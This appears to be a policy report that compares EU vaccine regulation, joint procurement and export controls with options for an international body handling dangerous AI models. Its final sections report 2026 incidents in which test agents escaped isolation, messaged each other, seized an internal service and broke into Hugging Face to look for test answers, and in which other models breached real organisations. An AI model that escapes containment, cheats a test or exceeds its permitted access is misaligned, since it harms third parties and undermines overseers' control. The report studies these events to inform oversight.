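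Public trust in the vaccine fell sharply. In a YouGov poll taken around the time of the suspensions, 61 per cent of people in France called the vaccine unsafe, up 18 points since February. In Germany 55 per cent did, up 15 points, and in Spain the share rose from 25 to 52 per cent. The poll does not show how much of the change was due to the suspensions and how much to the reported deaths, and many French and German respondents had distrusted the vaccine before March. The effect on uptake is harder to measure, because the new age limits reduced how many people were eligible.

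The governments that suspended vaccination early had some justification, since the danger they suspected turned out to be real. A four-day pause also does little direct harm, because the doses remain usable. The lasting damage came from governments announcing their own suspensions one after another, days before the common review they were all waiting for.

### What the EU made permanent

*Regulation (EU) 2022/123 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) turned the pandemic task force into a permanent but still advisory Emergency Task Force, which meets both during emergencies and to prepare for them. In an emergency, it must give developers free advice on their trial plans within 20 days of receiving complete information, and national authorities must take that advice into account. A government that wants to use an unauthorised medicine, as Britain and Hungary did, can first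 ask the task force for a recommendation. EMA must publish its assessment of a newly authorised medicine within seven days where possible, and the clinical data within two months.

The regulation also created a lower trigger, of a kind that WHO's members never added. A "major event" is a serious problem with medicines that affects more than one member state and needs urgent coordination, even if it is not a public health emergency. EMA, the Commission or a single government can raise one with a steering group in which every government has a seat, and the Commission may recognise the event if the group agrees. The group then recommends common action on the safety or supply of the medicines. In another AstraZeneca case, health authorities could use the group to agree on a joint position before ministers made announcements, but ministers could still ignore it.

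The task force has kept working between emergencies. It shifted its focus to preparedness in July 2023 and took on antimicrobial resistance in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Emergency Task Force (ETF)*. Its members therefore already know one another and the procedure when an outbreak begins, an advantage the UN's improvised Ebola mission lacked.

### Using the method on an AI model

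An AI body could follow the vaccine regulators by publishing in advance the test results that would justify restricting a model, as the FDA published its two-month rule. It could also make its first decision provisional, with deadlines for the developer to supply logs, further tests or access for outside experts, and a fixed date for the second review. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 gave no specific details of the concern behind it, so neither the company nor other governments could tell what evidence would get it lifted.

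The comparison with vaccines fails in one respect, because an AI developer may not need the international body's decision. A vaccine maker cannot sell its product until the regulator approves it, so it has a strong reason to hand over data quickly. An AI developer may have already released its model, in which case it benefits from delay, and the body must find a legal power to compel disclosure or offer something in return. For a hosted model, the body could create an incentive like the vaccine maker's by restricting access first and restoring it as the data come in. If the suspicion proved wrong, however, the restriction could needlessly disrupt hospitals and security teams that depend on the model.

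The evidence about a dangerous AI model is also weaker than the evidence about a vaccine. The vaccine trial compared how many of 170 illnesses occurred in each of two randomly chosen groups, but nobody can run a randomised trial of what criminals would do with a dangerous model. Testers can only find out what they manage to get a model to do, and failing to get it to do something does not prove that it can't. People who misuse a model also try to hide it, whereas a patient with a rare clot usually goes to a doctor, who may report it.

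For an open-weight model, a conditional approval would make little sense, because the regulator could not take it back. Governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine within a day by leaving the doses in refrigerators, but they cannot recall weights from other people's machines. The provisional decision would have to be to delay the release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after launching it as a hosted model. Twelve days would have been too short for any of the three stages of EMA's Pfizer-BioNTech review, the quickest of which took 20 days, but long enough for a review like the safety committee's in March 2021, provided the experts, the tests and the right of access were in place on the first day.

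## How the EU delegated vaccine buying and export control

The European Medicines Agency assessed vaccines, but governments had to buy them. In early 2020 the EU had no way to order a vaccine that did not yet exist. In June 2020 all 27 governments let the European Commission negotiate for them, and by November 2021 it had signed contracts worth about €71 billion. The Commission could commit governments to buying doses, whereas WHO's Director-General can only recommend measures. In January 2021 the Commission also took control of vaccine exports, but it had to withdraw part of its plan within hours.

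### Twelve days in April 2020

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt measures suited to "the economic situation", especially when a product is in severely short supply. The Commission must propose the measure, and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Unlike most EU laws, an Article 122 measure does not need the European Parliament's agreement.

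The Council had used this article in 2016 to create the Emergency Support Instrument, a fund for disasters inside the EU that operates only when the Council activates it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation activating the emergency support* (2020) is dated 2 April. Twelve days later, ministers adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2020/521* (2020), which covered spending from 1 February 2020 so that governments hit early would not lose out. It expired on 31 January 2022.

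The regulation also gave the Commission new powers to buy supplies on behalf of member states that agreed, or to buy them itself and then resell or donate them. Officials could combine the evaluation of bids and the award in one document and accept a scanned signature. They had to send the draft contract within 24 hours of the award, and could ask for delivery once they had sent it.

*EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (European Court of Auditors, 2022) reports that the Commission said it had no vaccine strategy when the Council adopted these changes in April. Ministers had delegated a general power to buy medical supplies, and two months later that power covered a vaccine purchase that nobody had planned when they delegated it.

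### Silence as consent

By then Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands were already buying for themselves. They had formed an alliance in May, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses. If they had continued, the other 23 member states would have had to compete with them for doses from the same factories. Instead the Commission took over the AstraZeneca talks for all member states, under an agreement set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on approving the agreement with Member States* (2020).

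The agreement provided for advance purchase contracts, under which the EU would pay part of a company's development and factory costs before anyone knew whether its vaccine worked. In return, member states could buy a fixed number of doses at a fixed price, and the EU's advance would count towards that price. If the vaccine failed, the EU might not get all of its money back.

Some contracts only gave governments an option to buy. If a contract obliged them to buy, the Commission had to send every government the detailed terms, and each government then had five working days to opt out. A government that did not opt out in that time authorised the Commission to sign in its name.

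This rule avoided the usual delays of consensus because a ministry that could not decide within a week joined the contract by default. A government that objected could stay out, but it could not block the contract if at least four others wanted it. The Commission also needed the support of four governments to open talks with a company.

Governments promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. A government that opted out of a contract could approach the manufacturer only after the Commission had signed. These rules protected the joint vaccine purchase from the kind of competition that had undermined the joint buying of masks.

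Five working days is a short time to consider a contract that runs for years. Hungary opted out of the third contract with Pfizer and BioNTech in May 2021. Poland stayed in but stopped accepting doses in 2022, when it had more than it could use, and Pfizer sued it in Brussels the following year. A similar rule would be safer for an AI body's emergency measures, which could expire after weeks, than for long-term spending commitments.

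### The board, the negotiators and the money

Two groups represented the member states. A steering board, with a senior official from each government, oversaw the talks and validated contracts before they were signed. The Commission and one member state co-chaired it. A smaller joint negotiation team dealt with the companies. The agreement provided for experts from six countries that could produce vaccines, though the auditors counted seven: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. In practice, team members from two countries and the Commission handled each manufacturer.

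The European Commission kept the final decision. Its *Commission Decision of 18.6.2020 approving the agreement with Member States* (2020) gave it exclusive responsibility for the process and required it to adopt a separate decision for each contract.

The Commission set aside €2.15 billion from the Emergency Support Instrument for advance payments, and member states added €750 million. Each government then paid for its own doses. Governments also took over part of the companies' legal risk. Someone harmed by a vaccine could still sue the manufacturer, but if they won, the country that gave the injection would pay the compensation and the company's legal costs. This protection did not cover wilful misconduct, gross negligence or breaches of EU manufacturing standards. Software companies might ask for similar protection if an AI body wanted them to release a security patch before they finished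 testing it.

### What the auditors found

The auditors compared the EU with Britain and the United States, which bought from some of the same companies.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of organised buying | 18 June 2020 | 17 April 2020 | 15 May 2020 |
| Doses secured | Up to 4.6 billion by November 2021 | 417 million by September 2021 | 1.7 billion by September 2021 |
| Priority over other buyers | In none of the eight advance contracts | In four of five advance contracts | By law, for all six manufacturers |
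| Company's legal risk | Member states reimburse most costs | Government reimburses costs | Immunity from lawsuits |

They concluded that the EU had obtained the vaccines it needed. By the end of 2021, companies had delivered nearly 952 million doses and 80 per cent of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated. The Commission had spread its orders over eight manufacturers and four technologies, which was sensible because most vaccines fail during development.

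The early contracts did little to ensure timely delivery, however. Four of the eleven stated that the company was not liable for delays. AstraZeneca delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses its contract provided for in the first quarter of 2021. The Commission sued, and in June a Brussels judge found that AstraZeneca had intentionally broken the contract by not using two of its factories to supply the EU. The court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September, long after the winter shortage that had prompted the lawsuit had ended, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose.

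The auditors attributed part of the problem to the choice of negotiators. The British and American teams included experts in supply chains and logistics. The Commission had not considered which skills its own team would need, and governments could send anyone they liked to the steering board. The formal tender did not make up for this, because price, volume and liability were already settled when a company received the invitation. The company then had ten days to respond, and the evaluators did not foresee the production problems that followed. The Commission set up a task force on manufacturing only in February 2021, eight months after buying began.

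In its published reply, *L’UE et l’acquisition de vaccins contre la COVID-19*, the European Commission called its start in June an extraordinary performance. Unlike London and Washington, it had needed to change the law and get 27 governments to agree. It also pointed out that the auditors had relied on public reports about the British and American contracts without reading the contracts themselves. Belgian law, which governs the EU's contracts, gives buyers strong remedies even where a contract doesn't mention them. The EU had also vaccinated its own people while exporting about two thirds of European-made vaccines to 167 countries.

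The Commission's defence is fair on speed, but it also supports having a procedure in place before a crisis. Ministers first called for cooperation on a vaccine on 20 February 2020, and the steering board was set up 119 days later. The first contract was signed only 70 days after that, on 27 August. The defence is weaker on delivery. A legal remedy can bring compensation or a new timetable months later, whereas the US government could make suppliers fill its manufacturers' orders first.

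### The largest contract and its missing records

In March 2021 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's President, conducted the preliminary talks on a third contract with Pfizer and BioNTech herself. It was the only contract for which the joint negotiation team took no part in the preliminary talks, contrary to the Commission's decision of June 2020. The steering board had agreed in mid-March to plan a meeting with scientific advisers about the vaccines needed for 2022, but it never took place. On 9 April the Commission presented the terms to the board, which agreed to launch the tender. The contract, signed on 19 May, covered 900 million doses with an option on 900 million more, together nearly two fifths of all the doses the EU secured.

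The auditors asked the Commission which experts had advised on the deal, when the talks had taken place and what records existed, but it gave them none of this information. In its reply to their report, the Commission maintained that it had bought the vaccines lawfully and described preliminary talks as a separate stage before the formal tender. It did not explain why the usual negotiators had been absent.

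Von der Leyen had also exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla. When a journalist asked to see them, the Commission refused. In January 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that the Commission's handling of the request was maladministration. The Commission argued that text messages are generally short-lived and contain nothing important enough to register as documents.

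The New York Times and its reporter Matina Stevi made a similar request, challenged the refusal in the EU's General Court, and won on 14 May 2025. The judges held that the Commission could not simply say it had no such messages, but had to explain credibly why it could not find them. It had not made clear whether someone had deleted them or whether the President had changed her phone. The ruling annulled the refusal but could not recover the messages. They may well have been trivial, but outsiders cannot check because they have neither the messages nor minutes of the talks.

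An official who needs a company to act within hours will phone its chief executive, and that is reasonable. An AI body could require a short written note of each call by the next day without slowing anyone down much.

### The secret clauses

In 2021, members of the European Parliament and private citizens asked for the vaccine contracts and the negotiators' declarations of no conflict of interest. The Commission published redacted versions, removing the negotiators' names, parts of the clauses on reimbursing companies, and some definitions. One of these was the definition of "best reasonable efforts", the standard several companies had promised to meet in delivering vaccines.

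On 17 July 2024 the General Court partly annulled these refusals. *The Commission did not give the public sufficiently wide access* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) summarises the court's reasoning. The public already knew that governments had agreed to reimburse the companies and why, and the Commission had not shown how releasing the full clauses would harm the companies' business. Nobody could check the declarations for a conflict of interest without knowing who had signed them.

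In a statement reproduced on the Dutch site 1848, the Commission said it had faced a "difficult balance". It said the contracts required confidentiality, that a breach could have led to damages claims at taxpayers' expense, and that it also had to protect its officials' privacy. It said it had given Parliament full information on the contracts. Von der Leyen (2023) had written to Parliament's president that members of Parliament's Covid committee would get access to them.

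Access for some members of Parliament is a safeguard, but they cannot discuss in public what they read in confidence. The concern for negotiators' privacy is understandable, but WHO lost trust in 2009 by hiding its influenza advisers' names for a similar reason.

The Commission appealed in September 2024 and had still not released the documents by March 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *‘Rule of law?’ European Commission defies court order* (2026). In June 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that it reject the appeals. In his view, anonymised declarations were not enough, and the reimbursement clauses did not affect when a company was liable to an injured person. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were then beginning their deliberations, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). By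 then the citizens had waited about five years. An AI body would do better to decide before an emergency which parts of an agreement with a company it will publish, and when, because hasty promises of secrecy are hard to undo.

### Acting first and asking the states afterwards

EU laws often leave details for the Commission to settle in implementing acts. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out how governments supervise these acts. Normally the Commission sends its draft to a committee of national representatives at least 14 days before they meet. Under the examination procedure, the stricter of two, the committee decides by qualified majority. The Commission may not adopt a draft on human health or safety if the committee reaches no such majority for or against it.

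If the underlying law allows it, Article 8 lets the Commission adopt an act before submitting it to the committee when there are "duly justified imperative grounds of urgency". As with an urgent recognition of a health emergency, the act applies at once and goes to the committee within 14 days. It lapses after six months at most, unless the underlying law sets a different limit.

The change matters most when governments disagree. A health measure ordinarily needs the support of a qualified majority before it can apply. Under the urgent procedure, it applies first and opponents need a qualified majority to remove it, so a divided committee leaves it in force until it expires. This favours action, as an emergency power should, and the expiry clause limits how long the Commission can benefit from the division.

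In an AI emergency, this method could allow a restriction on a hosted model to begin the same afternoon, while governments examined the evidence over the next two weeks. But a later vote would not prevent harm on the first day, for example to hospitals that lose a tool without notice. The Commission ran into a different first-day problem in January 2021.

### The export rules of 29 January 2021

AstraZeneca told the Commission on 4 December 2020 that it would miss its delivery target for the first quarter, and in late January 2021 it announced a much larger cut. The Commission suspected that doses made in the EU were going elsewhere. On 29 January it used the urgency procedure to require companies to get authorisation before exporting COVID-19 vaccines.

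Northern Ireland complicated the plan. To avoid customs checks at the Irish border, the withdrawal treaty's Northern Ireland Protocol kept it under EU rules on goods after the United Kingdom left the EU. A company could therefore send vaccines from Ireland to Northern Ireland without formally exporting them, and perhaps on to Great Britain. The Commission's first text closed this gap by invoking Article 16 of the Protocol, which lets either side take safeguard measures against serious economic or social difficulties.

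The Commission had consulted neither Ireland nor Britain. After the text appeared online, the Irish and British prime ministers spoke to von der Leyen. Before midnight, the Commission announced that it would not use Article 16. The export rules took effect the next day without it.

The urgency procedure allowed the Commission to bypass the committee of member states, where Ireland's representative could have objected. The Protocol still applied, and it requires a side considering safeguard measures to notify the other side without delay through their Joint Committee, consult it, and normally wait a month. In exceptional circumstances a side may act at once, and the Commission could perhaps have argued that a vaccine shortage in a pandemic qualified. Even so, it had skipped the notice and the talks, although it had known for eight weeks that deliveries would fall short and a phone call to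 Dublin would have quickly revealed the problem.

Von der Leyen told Parliament on 10 February that she deeply regretted the mistakes made in preparing the decision, but that the Commission had got it right in the end. The Commission corrected the mistake quickly, largely because the text was published and other governments saw it before it became law. The political damage lasted longer, as unionist politicians, who wanted to be rid of the Protocol, urged the British government to invoke Article 16 itself.

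The export scheme ran until the end of 2021, and authorities used it to block only one shipment, about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses due to go from Italy to Australia. The threat of refusal may have influenced other deliveries, but there is no good way to measure that.

An order to restrict an AI model could easily affect a country that had no part in the decision, as the US order of June 2026 did. An AI body could require its officials to call every government directly affected before an urgent order takes effect. It could limit the calls to an hour or two so that no government could use them to block the order.

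### A standing framework, with Parliament left out

The Emergency Support Instrument's COVID-19 activation ended in January 2022. The Council of the European Union replaced this improvised arrangement with a permanent framework, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2372* (2022), again under Article 122. The framework's emergency measures can be used only after the Commission recognises a public health emergency at Union level under Regulation 2022/2371. The Council then decides, on a proposal from the Commission, which measures to activate.

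Activation creates a Health Crisis Board, which coordinates the Council, the Commission, EU agencies and member states on medical supplies. The Commission lists the products and raw materials needed and monitors supply and demand, according to a Council text carried by Wired-Gov. The measures can also include buying for member states, much as in 2020, and compiling an inventory of factories and their suppliers. The Commission had no such inventory when it signed its first vaccine contracts.

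The Council can activate the measures for up to six months and can prolong them. They also end automatically if the Commission declares the emergency over, according to the text on EU Monitor, a site that tracks EU law. This limit is firmer than the one on WHO's temporary recommendations, which the Director-General both issues and renews, because the Commission carries out most of the EU measures but cannot extend them without the Council.

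Critics object that Parliament had no vote on the framework, either on its activation in April 2020 or on the permanent rules of 2022. Members of Parliament are the only EU politicians whom citizens elect directly, and they question the Commission in public. Critics add that Article 122 deals with the economic situation, and that the Council can describe almost any crisis as economic. In 2025 Parliament sued the Council over another use of the article, for €150 billion in defence loans.

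The Council's defenders reply that the treaty gives ministers this power and that each minister answers to a national parliament. The European Parliament still has to approve the EU's budget, and the courts can annul a measure that goes beyond the treaty article. The defenders can also point to April 2020, when the Council acted in twelve days and hospitals could not have waited for the ordinary legislative process.

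That reply is convincing for 2020 but much less so for 2022. The Commission proposed the permanent framework on 16 September 2021 without an impact assessment, "due to the urgency of the matter", according to a paper from the Council of the European Union. The Council then took 13 months to adopt it. The EU's official journal published the framework on 6 December 2022, the same day as Regulation 2022/2371, which had gone through a vote in Parliament. The Commission had proposed that regulation ten months before the framework, so a vote in Parliament might have delayed the framework somewhat, but there was no emergency deadline. The EU could have passed the standing rules through Parliament and left only the decision to activate them to the Council.

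## Two tests in 2026: a model held back and an intrusion by AI agents

Two events in 2026 give some idea of how governments might fare if they had to respond together to the public release of a dangerous AI model, which has not yet happened. In April, Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release, and chose for itself which companies and officials could use it. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible.

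### What Anthropic found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and wrote attacks that exploited many of them. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software.

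The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and published its results within six days of the announcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-defended system. AISI could work this fast because it had already built the network and Anthropic gave it access to the model.

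Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to find and fix flaws before other developers' models caught up. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, expected those models to catch up in six to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was also strong at hacking, the same month.

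The company made the decision alone. Graham told Axios that it had never formally planned to release this version to everyone, and that it decided against doing so because of feedback from a small group of early users. Holding back a model before customers depend on it is much easier than withdrawing it afterwards.

### Which governments got access, and when

Anthropic briefed senior US officials before it gave the model to any outsider, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. It also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks, power companies and other vital services defend their networks.

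But a briefing did not guarantee access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA still could not use the model. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, was already using it, and a Commerce Department testing centre reportedly was too. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the national cyber director was leading the government's response. The director was still negotiating access for civilian agencies. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff. Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA got full access at least seven weeks after the announcement, and that even then the White House had not set clear terms for using the model.

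European institutions waited about as long. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. On 1 June, 55 days after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements.

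Other authorities had less information. A May entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) incident database records that EU and Swiss authorities were assessing the model's risks while access remained restricted (OECD's *EU and Swiss Authorities Assess Cybersecurity Risks of Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026)). California's cybersecurity centre issued a bulletin three weeks after the announcement and dated the launch a week too late (California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026)).

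Anthropic had a reason to keep the list short, since each new user increased the risk of a leak. Unauthorised users reached the model anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. More users would not necessarily have made software safer, either. When the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June (9to5Mac, 2026), the partners were already finding flaws faster than anyone could check and patch them (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

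That argument is weaker for public agencies. CISA and ENISA needed to know which services were most exposed and what to tell them, and they could have worked that out from test results, without the model itself. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in late April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). An international body could have sent AISI's findings and a list of urgent patches to every government in the first week. Instead, a government's access depended largely on its relations with one American company.

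### What OpenAI saw before the intrusion

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, with some safeguards switched off so that the result would reflect their full ability. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and some then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, told its maker about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

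OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. The company had the information it needed, but not in one place. WHO's rules guard against scattered information by having local health workers report unusual illness immediately.

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected the intrusion early that week and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the agent used.

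OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to more misbehaving agents, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

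### What an outsider could have known

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew | What an international body could have learned from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Nothing |
| 27 June | OpenAI investigates an alert and lets the test continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents control an internal service | Nothing |
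| 16 July | Hugging Face knows how the intruder got in | An AI agent attacked Hugging Face, model unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations | Another OpenAI model had earlier escaped its test environment |
| 21 July | OpenAI is still investigating how far the agents got | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds that its models breached three organisations | Nothing about those breaches |
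| 28 July | OpenAI has found misused accounts on four other services | The same, without the services' names |
| 30 July | Anthropic has reached two of the three organisations | Anthropic's breaches |
| 26 August | OpenAI has reconstructed the events | The warnings of May, June and July |

Hugging Face was first compromised 46 days after the sighting in May and 14 days after the June alert. It noticed within two to four days. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the first compromise, the link to Hugging Face was made a day later, and the public acknowledgement came on the tenth day. Outsiders did not learn what the team had seen in May until 26 August, about three months later.

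Before 16 July, an international body could have known of the danger only if OpenAI had reported a near miss, as airlines do. Such a report might have prompted someone outside the company to ask why the test was still running. But it might not have stood out among many others, since developers often see models cheat on tests and nobody had yet been harmed.

Between 16 and 21 July the body could have asked every leading developer whether its agents had been in contact with Hugging Face, much as WHO asks governments to verify rumours. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and found all three of its breaches by the next day, which suggests that a developer can answer such a question quickly. But Anthropic knew what to look for from OpenAI's announcement. On 16 July a developer might have searched only its customers' activity and overlooked its own tests.

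The OECD's incident database had an entry on Anthropic's breaches dated 30 July, the day the company disclosed them. The entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (OECD, 2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. A monitor that relies on press coverage can be prompt, but it cannot record an incident before journalists report it.

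### Two more testers find breaches

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into three organisations, and that the earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic was able to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

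The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore called the breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That reading is reasonable, though one model kept attacking after it had recognised that its target was real. For the organisations affected, the cause mattered less than the delay. About three months passed between the first breach and its discovery. Anthropic then waited three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations, and another three to tell the public.

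The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that on 28 July it discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations online, and that it contained the problem within about an hour. Agents took 19 such actions across ten of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. AISI published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, and changed its testing rules (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026)).

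An international body that tests models in an emergency would run the same risk while working in a hurry. It would need secure facilities and a rule for reporting its own accidents before it could credibly ask companies to report theirs.

### What governments did

No government publicly took charge of the Hugging Face case. The National (2026) wrote on 23 July that it was unclear whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) declined to comment. Reuters had reported that Hugging Face notified the FBI, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish when it did so. Investigators may have worked privately, so the lack of public statements is weak evidence that they did nothing.

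Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the breach carried "material national security risks". At that point neither AISI nor the National Cyber Security Centre had published anything about it, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*. The government had responded faster in April, sending business leaders an open letter two days after AISI published its Mythos results. AISI had tested Mythos Preview itself, whereas two private companies held the evidence about the Hugging Face breach.

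Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The draft was dated 13 July, before the public knew of the intrusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft's reporting duty would not cover structured tests.

State officials took the first compulsory step that became public. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, about five weeks after the company's acknowledgement, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). The subpoena may establish who was at fault, but it came too late to help contain the breach.

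California, where OpenAI is based, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. The reports are exempt from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state may share them with the federal government, but the law firm's summary does not mention sharing them with other countries. A foreign government could therefore not know about a report that California had held for weeks.

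### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI took the strongest measures. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and all work on the main model involved on 25 July. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold eight days later. By then it had concluded that a coming model, Astra, met OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate such pauses "across labs and across countries".

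OpenAI gave something up by taking these steps, which makes them more credible than a promise. But the company decided when each began, what it covered and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders could partly check OpenAI's account of the incident because two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour and published their own report on 26 August. OpenAI had invited them to do so, and another company might not invite outside researchers.

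The company also changed its rules for staff who respond to alerts. In the most severe cases, they should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule resembles the cautious default that the Independent Panel proposed for new airborne viruses. An international body could not simply copy the rule, because a company loses only half an hour or so of computing to a false alarm, while stopping a model that hospitals use would do far more harm.

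### What the two cases can tell us about a public release

The Mythos case is good evidence that a developer may recognise a dangerous ability before anyone else and can then give defenders more time. Anthropic introduced Fable 5, a version of the later Mythos 5 with added safeguards, on 9 June, so the head start lasted about nine weeks. Nobody can tell how many attacks this prevented. The case is also weak evidence of how governments would act under pressure, because they had weeks to negotiate and no copies were circulating freely.

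The US order of 12 June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is closer to an emergency in that respect. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls the result a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along. SecurityWeek reported that more than 100 security specialists asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. But both models were hosted, so the government could restore access as easily as it had cut it off.

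A company planning to publish a model's weights would have to decide whom to warn while the model was still secret. The Mythos case suggests that without a list made in advance, some of the agencies that most need the warning would get it late.

The Hugging Face case is the better guide to the confusion of the first days because it involved real damage and an unknown attacker. A public release would be simpler in one way, because everyone would know from the first hour that the model existed and any government with enough computers could test it.

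The two companies solved the Hugging Face case because the agents' operator came forward, by accident at first and then willingly. Criminals running a downloaded model would not come forward, so their attack would be much harder to trace. Hugging Face said in its first notice that it could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to analyse the attack. Anthropic's hosted models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines. After a dangerous release, thousands of hospitals and small firms might face the same refusals, and few of them could run a large model themselves. Developers would need to approve such defenders for wider access before an emergency.

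The comparison fails on containment. OpenAI owned the machines, held the weights and wanted to stop the model. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used that family of models, but on 29 July, nine days after learning of its role, it found one more version still running. After an open-weight release, nobody would have a complete list of the machines to check.

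## When an AI incident must be reported, and what the rules miss

Outsiders learned of the summer's intrusions by AI agents only when the organisations involved announced them. Reporting laws could give governments earlier notice. The EU and California already have such laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. But most of their deadlines apply only after an AI system has caused serious harm, and none of the laws requires anyone to notify an international body.

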